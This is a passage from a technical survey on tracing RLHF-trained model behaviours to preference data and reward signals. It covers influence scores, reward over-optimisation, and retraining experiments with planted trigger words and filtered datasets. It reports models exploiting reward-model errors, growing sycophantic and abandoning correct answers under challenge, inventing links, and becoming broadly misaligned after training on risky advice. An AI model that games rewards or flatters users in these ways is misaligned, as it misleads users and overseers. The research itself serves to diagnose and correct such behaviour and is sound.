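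The evidence for this step is better for formatting. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) links reward-model biases to features unevenly distributed between preferred and rejected responses. *From Lists to Emojis* (2024) changed the data by adding pairs that favoured a particular format. These pairs made up less than 1% of the data but shifted the reward model significantly, and best-of-N selection, DPO and PPO all exploited the shift. A similar experiment on sycophancy could reverse a known share of the labels on mixed pairs, refit the reward model and check whether the mean reward gap moves as B predicts.

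### How OpenAI traced a habit to one reward

The mean reward gap can also help explain a behaviour that has already appeared. *Where the goblins came from* (April 2026) describes OpenAI's investigation of its models' growing tendency to mention goblins and gremlins in metaphors. After the launch of GPT-5.1, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%. After a further increase with GPT-5.4, the company found that the habit was concentrated among users who had chosen a "Nerdy" personality for the chatbot. This setting accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions, so mentions were nearly 80 times as frequent per response as in the rest of ChatGPT.

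Investigators then used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to compare reinforcement learning outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that did not. The reward signal OpenAI had designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out because it favoured the outputs with creature words in 76.2% of the audited datasets.

In effect, this comparison estimates the sign of the mean reward gap, with g equal to 1 for outputs that mention the creatures. Both outputs answer the same task, so the arbitrary constant C(x) cancels. The calculation uses only recorded outputs and their rewards, without gradients or influence functions. It probably takes less computation than any other attribution method in this field, if one already knows which behaviour to look for and can detect it with a word search.

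The 76.2% figure measures how widespread the preference was, but not how large. The comparison also can't separate the effect of the creatures from the effect of whatever accompanied them. If playful outputs score well and often contain goblins, outputs with goblins would score higher even if the reward didn't respond to the word itself.

OpenAI applied the reward only with the Nerdy prompt, but mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in samples without that prompt. The covariance formula leaves out this kind of spread between prompts. The habit may also have spread through training data, because developers reuse model outputs for supervised fine-tuning. A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many examples with goblins and gremlins, as well as other overused creatures, including raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

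OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data. GPT-5.5 had already started training by then. It mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 even without a Nerdy setting, and OpenAI added an instruction in Codex to suppress these mentions. OpenAI's account includes no comparison of models trained with and without the reward, so the evidence that the reward caused the habit is strong but circumstantial.

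OpenAI also does not say how it built the reward, which could have come from human comparisons, written rules or another model's judgement. The investigation therefore traces the behaviour to a reward signal but not to preference data. If the signal was a reward model fitted to comparisons, one could trace the behaviour to those comparisons by using the mean reward gap for goblins as the measured quantity f in the influence formula.

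### Describing a dataset by its concepts

OpenAI began with a known habit. *Anatomy of Post-Training*, from Goodfire, tries to list, before any training, the habits that a preference dataset will teach. For this, Bhalla and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents a language model's activations using many features. Each feature is active on relatively few texts, and many correspond to a recognisable concept, such as refusal or religious language.

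They applied this to Dolci, the Olmo 3 preference data. For each pair, they recorded which features were more active in the preferred response than in the rejected one, and they grouped features that tend to occur together. They then searched for patterns in two ways. In the global search, they grouped pairs whose responses concern similar topics, regardless of which response was preferred, and checked whether the labels in that group favour a concept more than the labels in the rest of the data do. In the prompt-specific search, they selected prompts of a certain kind and looked for what distinguishes their preferred responses.

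To test the predictions, Bhalla and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on Dolci with DPO and compared its responses before and after. Predicted and actual changes in the groups of features matched closely for the global search (R² = 0.9) and less well for the prompt-specific search (R² = 0.58). Many of the prompt groups contained only about 0.1% of the data, or around 260 pairs.

An R² of 0.9 is impressive, but the test was favourable because the prompts came from Dolci itself and the same features were used for both prediction and measurement. The experiments used DPO, although Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging*, a summary of this work, presents it as predicting what reinforcement learning will amplify.

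The prompt-specific search found behaviours that few people would think to test for. After DPO, the model praised users who asked nonsensical but profound-sounding physics questions, although its scores on general sycophancy tests hardly changed. When people asked for resources on sensitive topics, the model gave more links, nearly all of them invented. Goodfire also found a group of requests for stories in which characters pass gas in a pond and kill the fish. The preferred responses described the scene in detail and the rejected ones were refusals. After training, the model complied with such requests enthusiastically.

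Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Chunky Post-Training*, describe data in ordinary language instead of network features. Their tool, TURF, starts from an inappropriate response and looks for the feature of the prompt that triggered it. They applied it to the 940,000 supervised fine-tuning examples of Tülu 3:

1. A language model writes ten short descriptions of every prompt in the training data and ten of every response. An algorithm sorts the prompt descriptions into 25,000 groups.
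2. One language model describes the inappropriate response without knowing what is wrong with it. A second picks the descriptions that best explain the problem.
3. For each of these, the tool finds the 1,000 most similar response descriptions in the training data and counts which groups their prompts belong to.
4. The suspected trigger is the feature of the original prompt whose group has the highest count.

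Tülu 3 sometimes wrote unrequested code when a prompt used formal vocabulary. TURF found that 831 of the 1,000 matches had formal, elaborate prompts. The word "elucidate" appears about 2,000 times in the data, 85% of them in a single coding dataset. Tülu 3 also claimed that its developer, Ai2, had made other companies' models. TURF traced this to a group of only 220 prompts that teach the model who created it.

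The count in step 3 does not adjust for how common a prompt feature is in the data overall, so a feature found almost everywhere could also rank highly. The method is therefore better for suggesting explanations than for confirming them.

### Changing the pattern and retraining

These patterns are correlations, and testing whether one causes a behaviour requires changing it in the data and retraining the model. Preferred responses differ from rejected ones in many ways, and the model may learn only some of these differences. In one dataset in *BA-DPO* (2026), labellers favoured longer responses and responses with markdown formatting about equally, with log-odds of 0.99 and 0.98, or roughly 73% of the time. The labels alone would have suggested that both would increase, but DPO made the model's responses longer without raising its use of markdown beyond the variation between seeds.

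Perhaps labellers mostly preferred the longer response, which also tended to contain more formatting. The two features are connected in training. A version of DPO that penalises length cut responses to 138 tokens but raised the share with markdown to 70%, from a lower share with ordinary DPO.

Bhalla and colleagues had the same difficulty when they tried to remove what they had found. They first planted habits, such as mentioning goblins, in 5% of the prompts used for each training stage. The resulting model mentioned goblins in about half of its responses on a set of benchmarks. Four methods, including filtering the data and subtracting a score for the concept from the reward, substantially reduced the planted habits, though filtering worked less well for diffuse ones such as cheerfulness.

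Habits that were already in Dolci were harder to remove. Adjusting the reward restored refusals of harmful requests in models with 7 to 70 billion weights, and kept much of DPO's improvement on other tasks. But of four prompt-specific habits, only the invented links became reliably less common, and they were still more common than before DPO. General sycophancy hardly changed either. When the researchers targeted one kind of formatting, such as bold text, they often changed the use of tables and emojis too.

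The fan fiction persisted after retraining without the matching preference pairs. The supervised fine-tuning data turned out to contain a much larger group of similar examples. The pattern in the preference pairs was real but probably only part of the cause. Retraining revealed this, which a search limited to one stage of training can't do.

The clearest causal results come from Murray and colleagues. In about 250 of Tülu 3's training examples, the response rejects a question's false premise, such as that James Watt invented the airplane. The model learned to also reject true premises in questions with the same format, and denied that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod. In new training runs, the researchers varied the number of these examples and added others that correctly answer questions with true premises. Removing rejections and adding correct answers each made the mistake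 less common, and the models still rejected over 90% of false premises.

A second experiment concerned the phrase "I hope it is correct", which ended 93% of the training answers to two-part maths problems. When the researchers deleted the phrase from the data, the model never used it, and when they deleted it from some of the answers, its frequency changed accordingly.

Both experiments used supervised fine-tuning, where a link between data and behaviour is easiest to establish because the model imitates the examples directly. Murray and colleagues did not repeat the later stages of training. In the published Tülu 3 models, DPO and reinforcement learning strengthened some of the habits and weakened others, and the researchers found no simple way to predict which. One could adapt TURF to preference pairs by describing how the preferred response differs from the rejected one, but changing such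 a pattern would affect behaviour only through a reward model and a full reinforcement learning run.

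## Does a change in the reward predict a change in behaviour?

If a change in the reward reliably produced a matching change in behaviour, researchers could measure preference data's influence on the reward model and skip the reinforcement learning run. For that to work, deleting preference pairs has to change the rewards of responses that the policy actually gives. It also has to change those rewards by different amounts, because a shift common to all responses to a prompt cancels out. Finally, training has to run long enough for those differences to affect the policy.

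The change in behaviour depends on the policy as well as the reward model. Suppose β is 0.5 and deleting some pairs raises the reward for agreeing with a false claim by 0.5. An ideal policy that agreed 30% of the time would then agree 54% of the time, but one that agreed 0.1% of the time would agree only 0.3% of the time. For the same reason, the pair that changed a reward the most in the earlier example with three responses hardly affected agreement.

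In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) prove a general version of this for policy-gradient training on a single prompt without a KL penalty. They compare two rewards that differ only on responses the starting policy rarely gives. If those responses are improbable enough, the policies trained on the two rewards stay close together for a given training time. The probability threshold in the proof is very conservative. If the vectors representing the responses have length 1, it shrinks by a factor of about 22,000 for each unit of training time.

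After long training, though, a large enough reward gap can make even a very rare response common, so whether a given change in reward affects behaviour can depend on how long the model is trained.

### Accurate reward models that train policies slowly

Training also slows down when the reward model gives the policy's responses similar scores. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin and colleagues measure how much the scores differ using the reward variance, which is half the average squared gap between the scores of two responses sampled from the policy for the same prompt. Accuracy, the usual test of a reward model, depends only on which response in a pair scores higher, so a reward model can rank every pair correctly even when the scores are nearly equal.

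Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to the inverse cube root of the reward variance. Dividing the variance by 1,000 therefore multiplies this minimum time by 10. Low variance makes both the gradient and the higher derivatives small, so the gradient cannot grow quickly.

A perfectly accurate reward model can therefore be arbitrarily slow to improve a policy. A reward model that ranks almost every pair wrongly can work faster if it gives one good response a much higher score than the rest. The starting policy matters for the same reason. If the reward model singles out one response, a policy that often gives that response learns quickly, while a policy that almost never gives it learns slowly.

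To test this, Razin and colleagues used a public reward model, ArmoRM, as the true reward and trained five reward models on comparisons labelled by it. They varied the share of prompts for which the compared responses came from the policy, taking the others from UltraFeedback. For a sixth reward model, they compressed the gaps between the true rewards without changing the ranking. They put all the rewards on the same scale and trained a policy with 2.8 billion weights on each, using RLOO, a simpler alternative to PPO. Four of the six reward models had these properties:

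| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs from the policy | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Half from the policy | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| None from the policy | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Compressed true reward | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

After one pass through the prompts, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance, −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's responses, and −0.51 with accuracy on UltraFeedback. The correlation was highest, at 0.94, with an average of variance and accuracy. For the first couple of passes, training on some of the learned reward models raised the true reward more than training on the true reward itself, which had a variance of only 0.256. With longer training, this advantage disappeared, and the true reward of the policies trained on those models could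 fall.

The negative correlations for accuracy depend heavily on the artificial sixth model. The five trained reward models rank in the same order by variance as by accuracy on the policy's responses, so comparing them can't separate the effects of the two. The choice of test responses does matter, because the five models rank in nearly the opposite order by accuracy on UltraFeedback, and Razin and colleagues found that models accurate only on UltraFeedback tended to train worse policies.

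A second experiment used four public reward models to train several Pythia and Llama policies. Which reward model produced the largest gain in true reward depended on the starting policy. One reward model had the highest variance for every policy and raised its own reward the most, but it was inaccurate, so the true reward did not rise to match.

An influence score calculated on a fixed validation set measures the change in loss on chosen responses. It does not measure how often the policy gives such responses or how far apart their rewards are, although both affect the policy's behaviour. Two policies trained on the same reward model would therefore get identical influence scores for every preference pair, even if one of them hardly responded to the reward.

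How much a change in the reward affects behaviour also depends on the training algorithm. For example, GRPO would partly cancel a change that halved every reward gap, because it rescales the rewards before each update.

### When a higher reward stops meaning a better response

A policy that moves far from the reference policy gives responses unlike those in the preference data. Gao, Schulman and Hilton studied the consequences in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human labellers, trained other reward models on its choices and optimised policies against those. As the policy moved away from its starting point, the gold reward rose at first and then fell, even though the learned reward kept rising. For best-of-N selection, the gold reward followed the formula

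gain = d · (a − b·d), where d is the square root of the KL divergence

The gain peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to zero at d = a/b. Since d is the square root of the KL divergence, the gain reaches zero at four times the KL divergence of the peak. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports similar declines across alignment methods and model sizes. The gain also declines under DPO, although DPO has no separate reward model.

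Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, added the amount of preference data to this picture. In their theory, the gain in true reward can be no larger than roughly

σ · √(2 · min(K, log M))

where σ is the spread of true rewards, K the permitted KL divergence and M the number of comparisons. The reasoning is that training amounts to choosing the best of many random responses. The best of m draws from a normal distribution is about σ√(2 log m) above average, and M comparisons can provide information about at most 2M responses. Allowing K to grow beyond log M adds no useful information and risks exploiting the reward model's errors.

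Aouad and colleagues tested this using a gold model with 70 billion weights and datasets of 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest reward model, √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gain, log M explained 99.0%, and M itself explained 57%. They selected or reweighted existing responses and did not train policies, so the result has yet to be confirmed for reinforcement learning.

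If the law holds there, deleting a random tenth of 300,000 pairs would lower √log M by only 0.4%, so overall quality would be a poor measure for attribution experiments. Deleting a carefully chosen tenth could still change one behaviour a great deal.

Attribution needs a link between the learned reward and behaviour, which can hold even when over-optimisation has separated the learned reward from quality. An over-optimised policy still moves towards responses with a high learned reward, so changes in that reward on its current responses remain informative about its behaviour. Loss on a fixed set of human-labelled pairs can miss such changes entirely. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) gives the example of a reward model that accidentally learned to score apologies highly. If few validation responses contained apologies, that error would barely affect the validation loss,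 but a policy could exploit it in every response.

### Benchmark scores and trained policies

Studies that train policies on many reward models offer a more direct test. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, come closest to attribution because their ten reward models differed only in the share of training labels randomly reversed. They used each reward model in turn as the true reward for the other nine. They scored each policy by its gain in true reward, divided by the gain from training on the true reward directly.

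Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, compared 113 reward models on a benchmark of factuality, mathematics, safety and other skills. They used each to choose the best of 16 responses, and trained policies with PPO on 17 of them. Shang and colleagues trained four policies on each of 13 reward models. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tested how well reward models predict the preferences of particular users. The correlations between accuracy and results were:

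| Study | Best-of-N selection | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| Malik and colleagues | 0.87 | 0.72 |
| Shang and colleagues (rank correlation) | Not tested | Below 0.4, sometimes negative |
| *Personalized RewardBench* (rank correlation) | 0.26 | 0.37 |

The correlation of 0.72, calculated from the published scores, is misleading because three of the 17 reward models were deliberately bad, trained on reversed preferences. Without them, the correlation is −0.72. Nine reward models with benchmark scores from 50 to 69 all produced policies scoring about 60 on downstream tasks, so accuracy made almost no difference in this range. Three others scored 69 to 73, but their policies reached only 54 to 56, compared with 54 before training. These three were built on Llama Instruct, whereas the policy was a Tülu model. Malik and colleagues found that PPO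 worked much better when the reward model and the policy came from the same lineage.

Best-of-N selection is easier to predict because the policy stays fixed and the reward model only chooses among its responses. PPO changes the policy, and training on one kind of prompt can affect responses to another. Wen and colleagues found that accuracy on mathematics problems had a rank correlation of 0.61 with best-of-N results on mathematics, but only 0.15 with PPO results. Accuracy on a validation set that targets a single behaviour could also predict PPO results poorly. However, Wen and colleagues reversed labels at random, so their experiment did not test whether a reward change aimed at one behaviour has the expected effect.

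More accurate reward models can also produce worse policies. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among the best reward models, higher scores on the original RewardBench were associated with worse results after RLHF. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) compared reward models that reason before giving a verdict with ones that give only the verdict. The reasoning models were more accurate on fixed tests, but policies trained with the verdict-only models reached a higher peak rating in seven of eight matched configurations.

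Better tests improve the predictions. Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, studied 14 reward models for mathematics. They plotted learned and true reward as best-of-N selection grew stronger, then divided the area between the two curves by the area under the true-reward curve. This measure explained more than 70% of the variation in PPO results, whereas existing benchmarks explained little. It requires over 500,000 generated responses for each reward model, so Kim and colleagues looked for a substitute that needed fewer. Comparing several correct and incorrect solutions from many different models worked well, but comparing human solutions with those of an early GPT-4 model worked badly, partly because the human solutions were much shorter.

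The benefit of using test responses from the policy itself is less clear. Experiments by Razin and colleagues favour them, but Wen and colleagues found no consistent advantage over responses from other models, and Shang and colleagues found that weighting test responses by their probability under the policy did not reliably help. However, these studies measured ranking accuracy across whole reward models, whereas the covariance formula uses the size of each reward change and how it relates to one behaviour.

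### When the sign of the reward gap is enough

For short training under a strong KL penalty, researchers may need only the sign of the mean reward gap. The theory and the best-of-N experiment in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* support this.

The theory does not determine how strong the penalty has to be. In the earlier example with three responses, the sign becomes unreliable at a KL divergence of only 0.05, compared with 1.84 for choosing the best of 16 responses. That example is unfavourable because the mean gap is small. If the agreeing responses have higher rewards at every percentile, the ideal policy agrees more often for any β. Comparing whole distributions is therefore safer than comparing means, and it requires no additional scoring.

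Ordinary gradient steps can still move behaviour the other way at first, because a response's weight grows in proportion to both its probability and its advantage. Suppose the best response has a reward of 1 and a probability of 1%, a mediocre one has a reward of 0.8 and a probability of 20%, and the rest have a reward of −1. The mediocre response's weight initially grows about 17 times as fast, so the best response becomes less likely relative to it, although the ideal policy would favour the best response.

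Shang and colleagues prove that the policy can remain stuck near a mediocre response for an arbitrarily long time if the best response is rare enough. Wrongly giving the mediocre response a low reward avoids this. A mislabelled preference pair could therefore improve the trained policy, even though it makes the reward model less accurate.

The same rule gives the initial change in a behaviour g as

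Σ π(y)² · (g(y) − average g) · (r(y) − average r)

The sum for gradient steps weights each response by π(y)², while the covariance uses π(y), so gradient steps give more weight to common responses. In the example with three responses, the covariance is +0.018 but the sum for gradient steps is −0.007. The first gradient steps would therefore reduce agreement, while the ideal policy under a strong KL penalty would agree slightly more. With only two responses, the signs always match. Neither formula describes language models exactly, because they share weights between responses, but a clear gap between two common kinds of response is much safer to rely on than a small average gap across many kinds.

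Some evidence also suggests that the policy's response to a reward is predictable after longer training. *PoEM* (2026) predicts the policy that reinforcement learning would produce for a new reward by combining policies already trained on other rewards. If the new reward is a weighted sum of the old ones, the optimal policy's log-probabilities are a matching combination of the existing policies' log-probabilities, apart from a constant for each prompt. The method also works approximately for other rewards, because trained policies tend to vary in only a few main directions. For attribution, researchers could train policies on a few reward models fitted without some of the preference data, then use those policies to predict the effects of many other deletions.

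### Testing the same deletions at both levels

A decisive experiment would measure how the same deletions affect both the reward model and the policy. Researchers could choose 20 groups of preference pairs, some for their high influence scores and some at random, then delete each group in turn and refit the reward model each time. Refitting would keep errors in the influence formula out of the comparison.

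For each refitted reward model, researchers would record the change in loss on a fixed validation set and use the covariance formula to predict the change in behaviour from the original policy's responses. They would then train new policies on each refitted model, starting from the same reference policy, and measure how the behaviour actually changed.

Several seeds are necessary because random variation between training runs limits how closely even a perfect prediction can match the results. If the true effects of the 20 deletions have a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, and results for the same deletion vary by as much across seeds, a perfect prediction would correlate at about 0.71 with the results of one run per group. With four runs per group, the limit rises to 0.89, but this requires training 80 policies, plus a few on all the data as a baseline.

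If the validation loss predicts the changes in behaviour nearly as well as this limit allows, attribution can stop at the reward model. If only the covariance predicts them that well, researchers can still avoid retraining the policy, but they have to calculate influence on the policy's own responses. If both fail, they need a method that follows the training run. The result may depend on how far the policy moves, so the experiment should use at least two values of β and measure behaviour at several checkpoints.

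## Do attribution scores predict what retraining does?

Researchers calculate influence scores to avoid retraining, so the scores are useful only if they match what retraining would do. Results so far vary widely. Removing the top-ranked pairs cut harmful responses by 63% in the OLMo 2 experiment, but the pruning test by Fein and Aranguiz-Dias raised a reward model's accuracy by at most 1.5%, and RL-IF's predictions correlated only weakly with retraining. Four studies from 2026 help explain why the results differ. None of them trained a policy on a reward model fitted to preferences, but their controls would also work in that setting.

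### A planted behaviour with a known cause

Nautiyal trained Qwen2.5-1.5B to answer prompts containing the made-up word "frobnitz" with another made-up word, "QZXBT", so that the cause of the behaviour would be known in advance. Supervised fine-tuning on ten examples produced a weak version of the behaviour, which 1,000 steps of GRPO then reinforced. During the first 200 steps, a random half of the rollouts each received a bonus of 8 if they contained QZXBT. A good attribution method should pick out the rollouts that received the bonus, about 9% of the total.

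Retraining confirmed that the bonus rollouts contribute to the behaviour. Removing them lowered the share of 20 test prompts on which the model produced the word by 35, 15 and 30 percentage points on three seeds. Removing the same number of other rollouts at random did not change the share on any seed. These runs used an earlier version of the experiment, in which the bonus lasted throughout training. On the first seed, the model still produced the word 65% of the time without the bonus rollouts, apparently because of the ten fine-tuning examples.

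The attribution methods were much less convincing. BehaviorTrace, the evaluation software released with the study, compares each method with simple controls. The table gives the share of top-ranked rollouts that had really earned the bonus:

| Ranking | Seed 0 | Seed 1 | Seed 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity to the behaviour's gradient | 40.4% | 38.3% | 42.1% |
| TracIn | 40.2% | 39.2% | 41.3% |
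| Size of the gradient alone | 42.2% | 39.6% | 38.5% |
| Random choice from all steps | 8.7% | 10.0% | 8.1% |
| Expected from random choice among early steps with a non-zero gradient | 47.2% | 46.8% | 43.2% |

Every targeted method beats chance by a factor of four or more, but the size of the gradient does about as well, even though it contains no information about QZXBT. In GRPO, a group of responses with equal rewards contributes no gradient. The bonus made rewards unequal, so large gradients mark the steps in which the bonus was active. The targeted methods had mostly found the steps in which the model learned something. They could not distinguish between rollouts within a step, because this part of the study used one combined gradient for all 16.

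Nautiyal then calculated a separate gradient for each of a new set of responses from the model at step 100, and tested whether each method ranked responses with QZXBT above responses without it in the same group. By then 82% to 93% of responses contained the word, so a response without it was unusual for the model. Fluency, measured as the average log-probability of a response's tokens, therefore predicted the word's presence at least as well as any gradient method. On the third seed, fluency had an AUC of 0.72, compared with 0.67 for the best method based on gradient direction.

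After a correction for fluency, the results depended on the seed. Across three seeds, gradient direction had AUCs of 0.49, 0.62 and 0.63, and gradient size had AUCs of 0.73, 0.52 and 0.74. Even generating new responses from the second model lowered the AUC for direction from 0.62 to 0.53. Someone who ran the experiment with only one seed could have concluded that direction is predictive and size is not, or the reverse.

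On all three seeds, the gradient of the QZXBT tokens alone pointed partly in the same direction as a target built from the word's occurrences in the model's own responses, with cosine similarities of 0.23, 0.11 and 0.30. A target built by placing the word at the start of a reply gave −0.03, 0.00 and −0.11. The signal disappears in the gradient of a whole response, where the word is a few tokens among many, so scoring tokens or short passages may work better than scoring rollouts. It is unclear what the equivalent would be for sycophancy, which is not tied to a single word.

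A text search would have found QZXBT perfectly, so the gradient methods did poorly on an easy case. But the study did not test RL-IF, and it covered only one small model. The reward was a programmed bonus, so there were no preference pairs to trace. With a learned reward model, errors in estimating a pair's effect on the reward would add to the errors seen here.

### Filtering that rarely beats random removal

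In the OLMo filtering study mentioned earlier, Rosser and Lee examined behaviours that nobody had planted. They used supervised fine-tuning, where attribution should be easier than in RLHF. They fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B on 25,000 examples and chose seven behaviours, including using bold text, presenting both sides of an issue, telling users their feelings are valid, and refusing harmful requests. They ranked the examples for each behaviour using a language-model judge, a probe, comparisons of activations, and EK-FAC. They then removed the top 10% or 25%, retrained, and compared the results with those from removing examples at random.

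Filtering clearly changed only refusal. Fewer than 0.2% of the examples combined "valid" with a word like "feelings", yet removing the top-ranked 10% of examples did not make the model say "your feelings are valid" less often. Deleting every bold marker from the training data did not reduce bold text either.

Rosser and Lee suspect that the model already had most of these behaviours before fine-tuning. Its earlier training included Tülu 3 data, and almost any further training as an assistant may bring them out. In support of this, training on coding problems alone produced all the behaviours to some degree, except refusal. Refusal returned when they added the top-ranked quarter of the examples for refusal to the coding data. For the other behaviours, the influential examples may have been in an earlier stage of training.

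The methods did work when the cause was concentrated. As a positive control, Rosser and Lee mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 harmless ones. Training on such advice makes a model give harmful answers on unrelated subjects too, an effect known as emergent misalignment. They removed 6,000 examples by each method and retrained:

| Method for choosing the removed examples | Share that were risky advice | Misaligned responses after retraining |
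|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | – | 18.7% |
| Random | 50% | 13.9% |
| EK-FAC | 71% | 12.2% |
| Activations | 68% | 6.1% |
| Probe | 76% | 2.7% |
| Language-model judge | 97% | 0% |

EK-FAC found slightly more of the risky advice than the activation method did, but removing the examples it selected had much less effect. Unless this difference comes from variation between training runs, a method that finds more examples from the right source does not necessarily find the ones that most affect the model.

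The fine-tuning behind the main negative result was short, and only 49% of the resulting model's responses were usable assistant answers, compared with 98% for Ai2's released model. This weakens the result, because behaviours that were only half learned may respond to filtering differently. Poor training also made one filtering run look successful when it wasn't. Removing the examples chosen by a probe seemed to stop the model from mentioning ethical frameworks, but that run had failed to turn the model into an assistant at all, and the model scored low on every other behaviour too.

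### A behaviour spread across the preference pairs

Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) ran the study closest to RLHF, *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*. They asked OLMo 3 7B factual questions that it answered correctly, then challenged the answer. The model abandoned its correct answer in 12% of cases after supervised fine-tuning and in 32% after DPO on about 260,000 preference pairs.

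Nothing in the pairs looks like the cause. Only 11 contain a factual correction from the user, and none of them shows the model giving in. A language-model judge found that preferred responses agreed with users no more often than rejected ones. When only one response in a pair endorsed a false premise, it was the preferred one 10.6% of the time. Based on the statistic from *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, which counts such choices, one would expect training to reduce agreement. That statistic measures something slightly different from giving in under pressure, but searching the pairs for agreeable responses would not have revealed the problem.

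Blank and colleagues traced most of the increase to the models that wrote the responses. In half the data, Qwen3-32B wrote every preferred response and the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B wrote every rejected one. The larger model gives in to challenges about 22 times as often as the smaller one. They also trained policies on 15 pairings of models, and the logarithm of the ratio between the two models' rates of giving in explained 76% of the variation in the trained policy's rate. The policy seems to learn what distinguishes one writer from the other, including habits that its responses barely show.

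They then applied the probe method that had worked on OLMo 2. Removing as many as 60,000 of the top-ranked pairs had little effect. Training on random samples of the pairs written by the two Qwen models shows why:

| Random pairs used for DPO | Correct answers abandoned |
|---|---|
| None | 12.5% |
| 10,000 | 14.3% |
| 20,000 | 17.9% |
| 50,000 | 27.3% |
| 75,000 | 31.1% |
| 100,000 | 33.0% |

About 75,000 random pairs are enough to produce the full behaviour, and the dataset still contains far more than that after 60,000 are removed. Between 20,000 and 50,000 pairs, each additional 10,000 raises the rate by about 3 percentage points, but between 75,000 and 100,000 the gain is less than 1 point. Deleting pairs from the full dataset would therefore have little effect on the rate, even if some pairs contributed more than others.

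To check for such differences, Blank and colleagues selected the 25,000 pairs in which an instruction to yield to social pressure most increased the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one. Training on these pairs with Ai2's settings produced no more sycophancy than training on 25,000 random pairs. With more aggressive settings, the difference was under 3%. The same selection method worked on another preference dataset, which makes it more likely that the cause is diffuse in the OLMo 3 data rather than redundant.

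The study used DPO and similar methods that train directly on preference pairs, so it does not show whether training through a separate reward model would produce the same habit. The result also depends on how the user objects. When the objection named a specific wrong answer, the model gave in 97.5% of the time before DPO and 96.7% afterwards, so by that measure there was no increase to attribute.

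### Removing, reversing and rewriting

Changing what a model learns from an example usually has a larger effect than removing the example. When Blank and colleagues reversed the labels on the pairs written by the two Qwen models, the rate at which the policy abandoned its answers fell from over a third to 0.6%, below the 12.5% measured before DPO. The reversed pairs had trained the policy to keep its answers, which removing them could not do. They also trained it to imitate a weak model, and its accuracy on a general knowledge test dropped from 58% to 39%.

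The size of this difference follows from the Bradley-Terry loss. Let m be the reward model's score for the preferred response minus its score for the rejected one. The pair pulls on the reward model's weights with strength σ(−m). Deleting it removes that pull, while reversing it also adds a pull of strength σ(m) in the opposite direction. The two strengths add up to 1, so to a first approximation

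(effect of reversing) / (effect of deleting) = 1/σ(−m) = 1 + eᵐ

The ratio of the effect of reversing a pair to the effect of deleting it is 2 when the pair's scores are equal, and 8.4 when the reward model already ranks the pair correctly by 2 points. In the ten-pair example, deleting one pair that favours agreement lowers the reward for agreeing by 0.18, and reversing it lowers the reward by 0.41. A pair that the reward model fits well can therefore have a small effect when deleted and a large effect when reversed. Both results are correct, but only deletion measures what the pair contributed. This difference may also help explain why reversing labels on OLMo 2 had a larger effect than removing the same pairs.

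*From Reweighting to Rewriting* made the same comparison in supervised fine-tuning. The target behaviour was declining to answer questions that have no reliable answer. For each of four models, the study used EK-FAC to select the training examples estimated to help the behaviour most and those estimated to harm it most, 2.5% of the data in each case. It then deleted these examples, doubled their weight, or replaced their responses, keeping the order of the training data fixed.

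Deleting or doubling the examples had weak effects, sometimes in the wrong direction, and other weights did not produce a consistent pattern. Replacing the responses with ones that decline to answer worked much better. The table shows how often each model declined when it should have:

| Model | Original data | Random examples rewritten | "Helpful" examples rewritten | "Harmful" examples rewritten |
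|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-1B | 35.4% | 38.5% | 43.0% | 49.0% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 47.5% | 47.6% | 56.1% | 63.2% |
| Gemma3-4B | 42.0% | 47.5% | 62.8% | 49.3% |
| OLMo2-7B | 46.9% | 50.2% | 59.7% | 63.3% |

Rewriting the selected examples worked better than rewriting random ones in all four models, so the scores carry some information. On OLMo2-1B, the influence ranking also worked better than rankings by gradient size, by loss and by a probe, so it passed the control that the methods in BehaviorTrace failed. But ignoring the sign of the scores worked about as well as using it. The influence formula seems to have found examples on the right subject, many of them questions without an answer, but was much less reliable at identifying whether the existing responses helped or harmed.

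Rewriting examples tests something different from attribution. In the influence formula, replacing an example changes behaviour by the new version's influence minus the old one's, divided by the number of examples. The total change can be large even if the old version had no influence. A developer who wants to correct a habit may still do better by using influence scores to find examples and then rewriting them. For preference data, *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* takes a similar approach by adding pairs in which the response with the unwanted feature is rejected.

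A developer should also check for side effects. On OLMo2-7B, the same method made the model refuse harmful requests more often, but the model's score on a test that penalises refusing harmless ones fell from 0.52 to 0.25.

### A protocol for a learned reward model

Testing a whole set of influence scores takes many training runs. Liu and colleagues needed 9,600 runs per simulated robot to test RL-IF, which was feasible only because each run was short. For a language model trained with a learned reward, testing one specific claim makes more sense, for example that 2,000 identified preference pairs increase the model's agreement with false claims by 10 percentage points. The following protocol combines the controls from the studies above.

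1. **State the claim before retraining.** Fix the behaviour measure, the test prompts, the group of pairs and the predicted change. Check that the behaviour has room to change in that direction, unlike the 97.5% rate in the OLMo 3 study.
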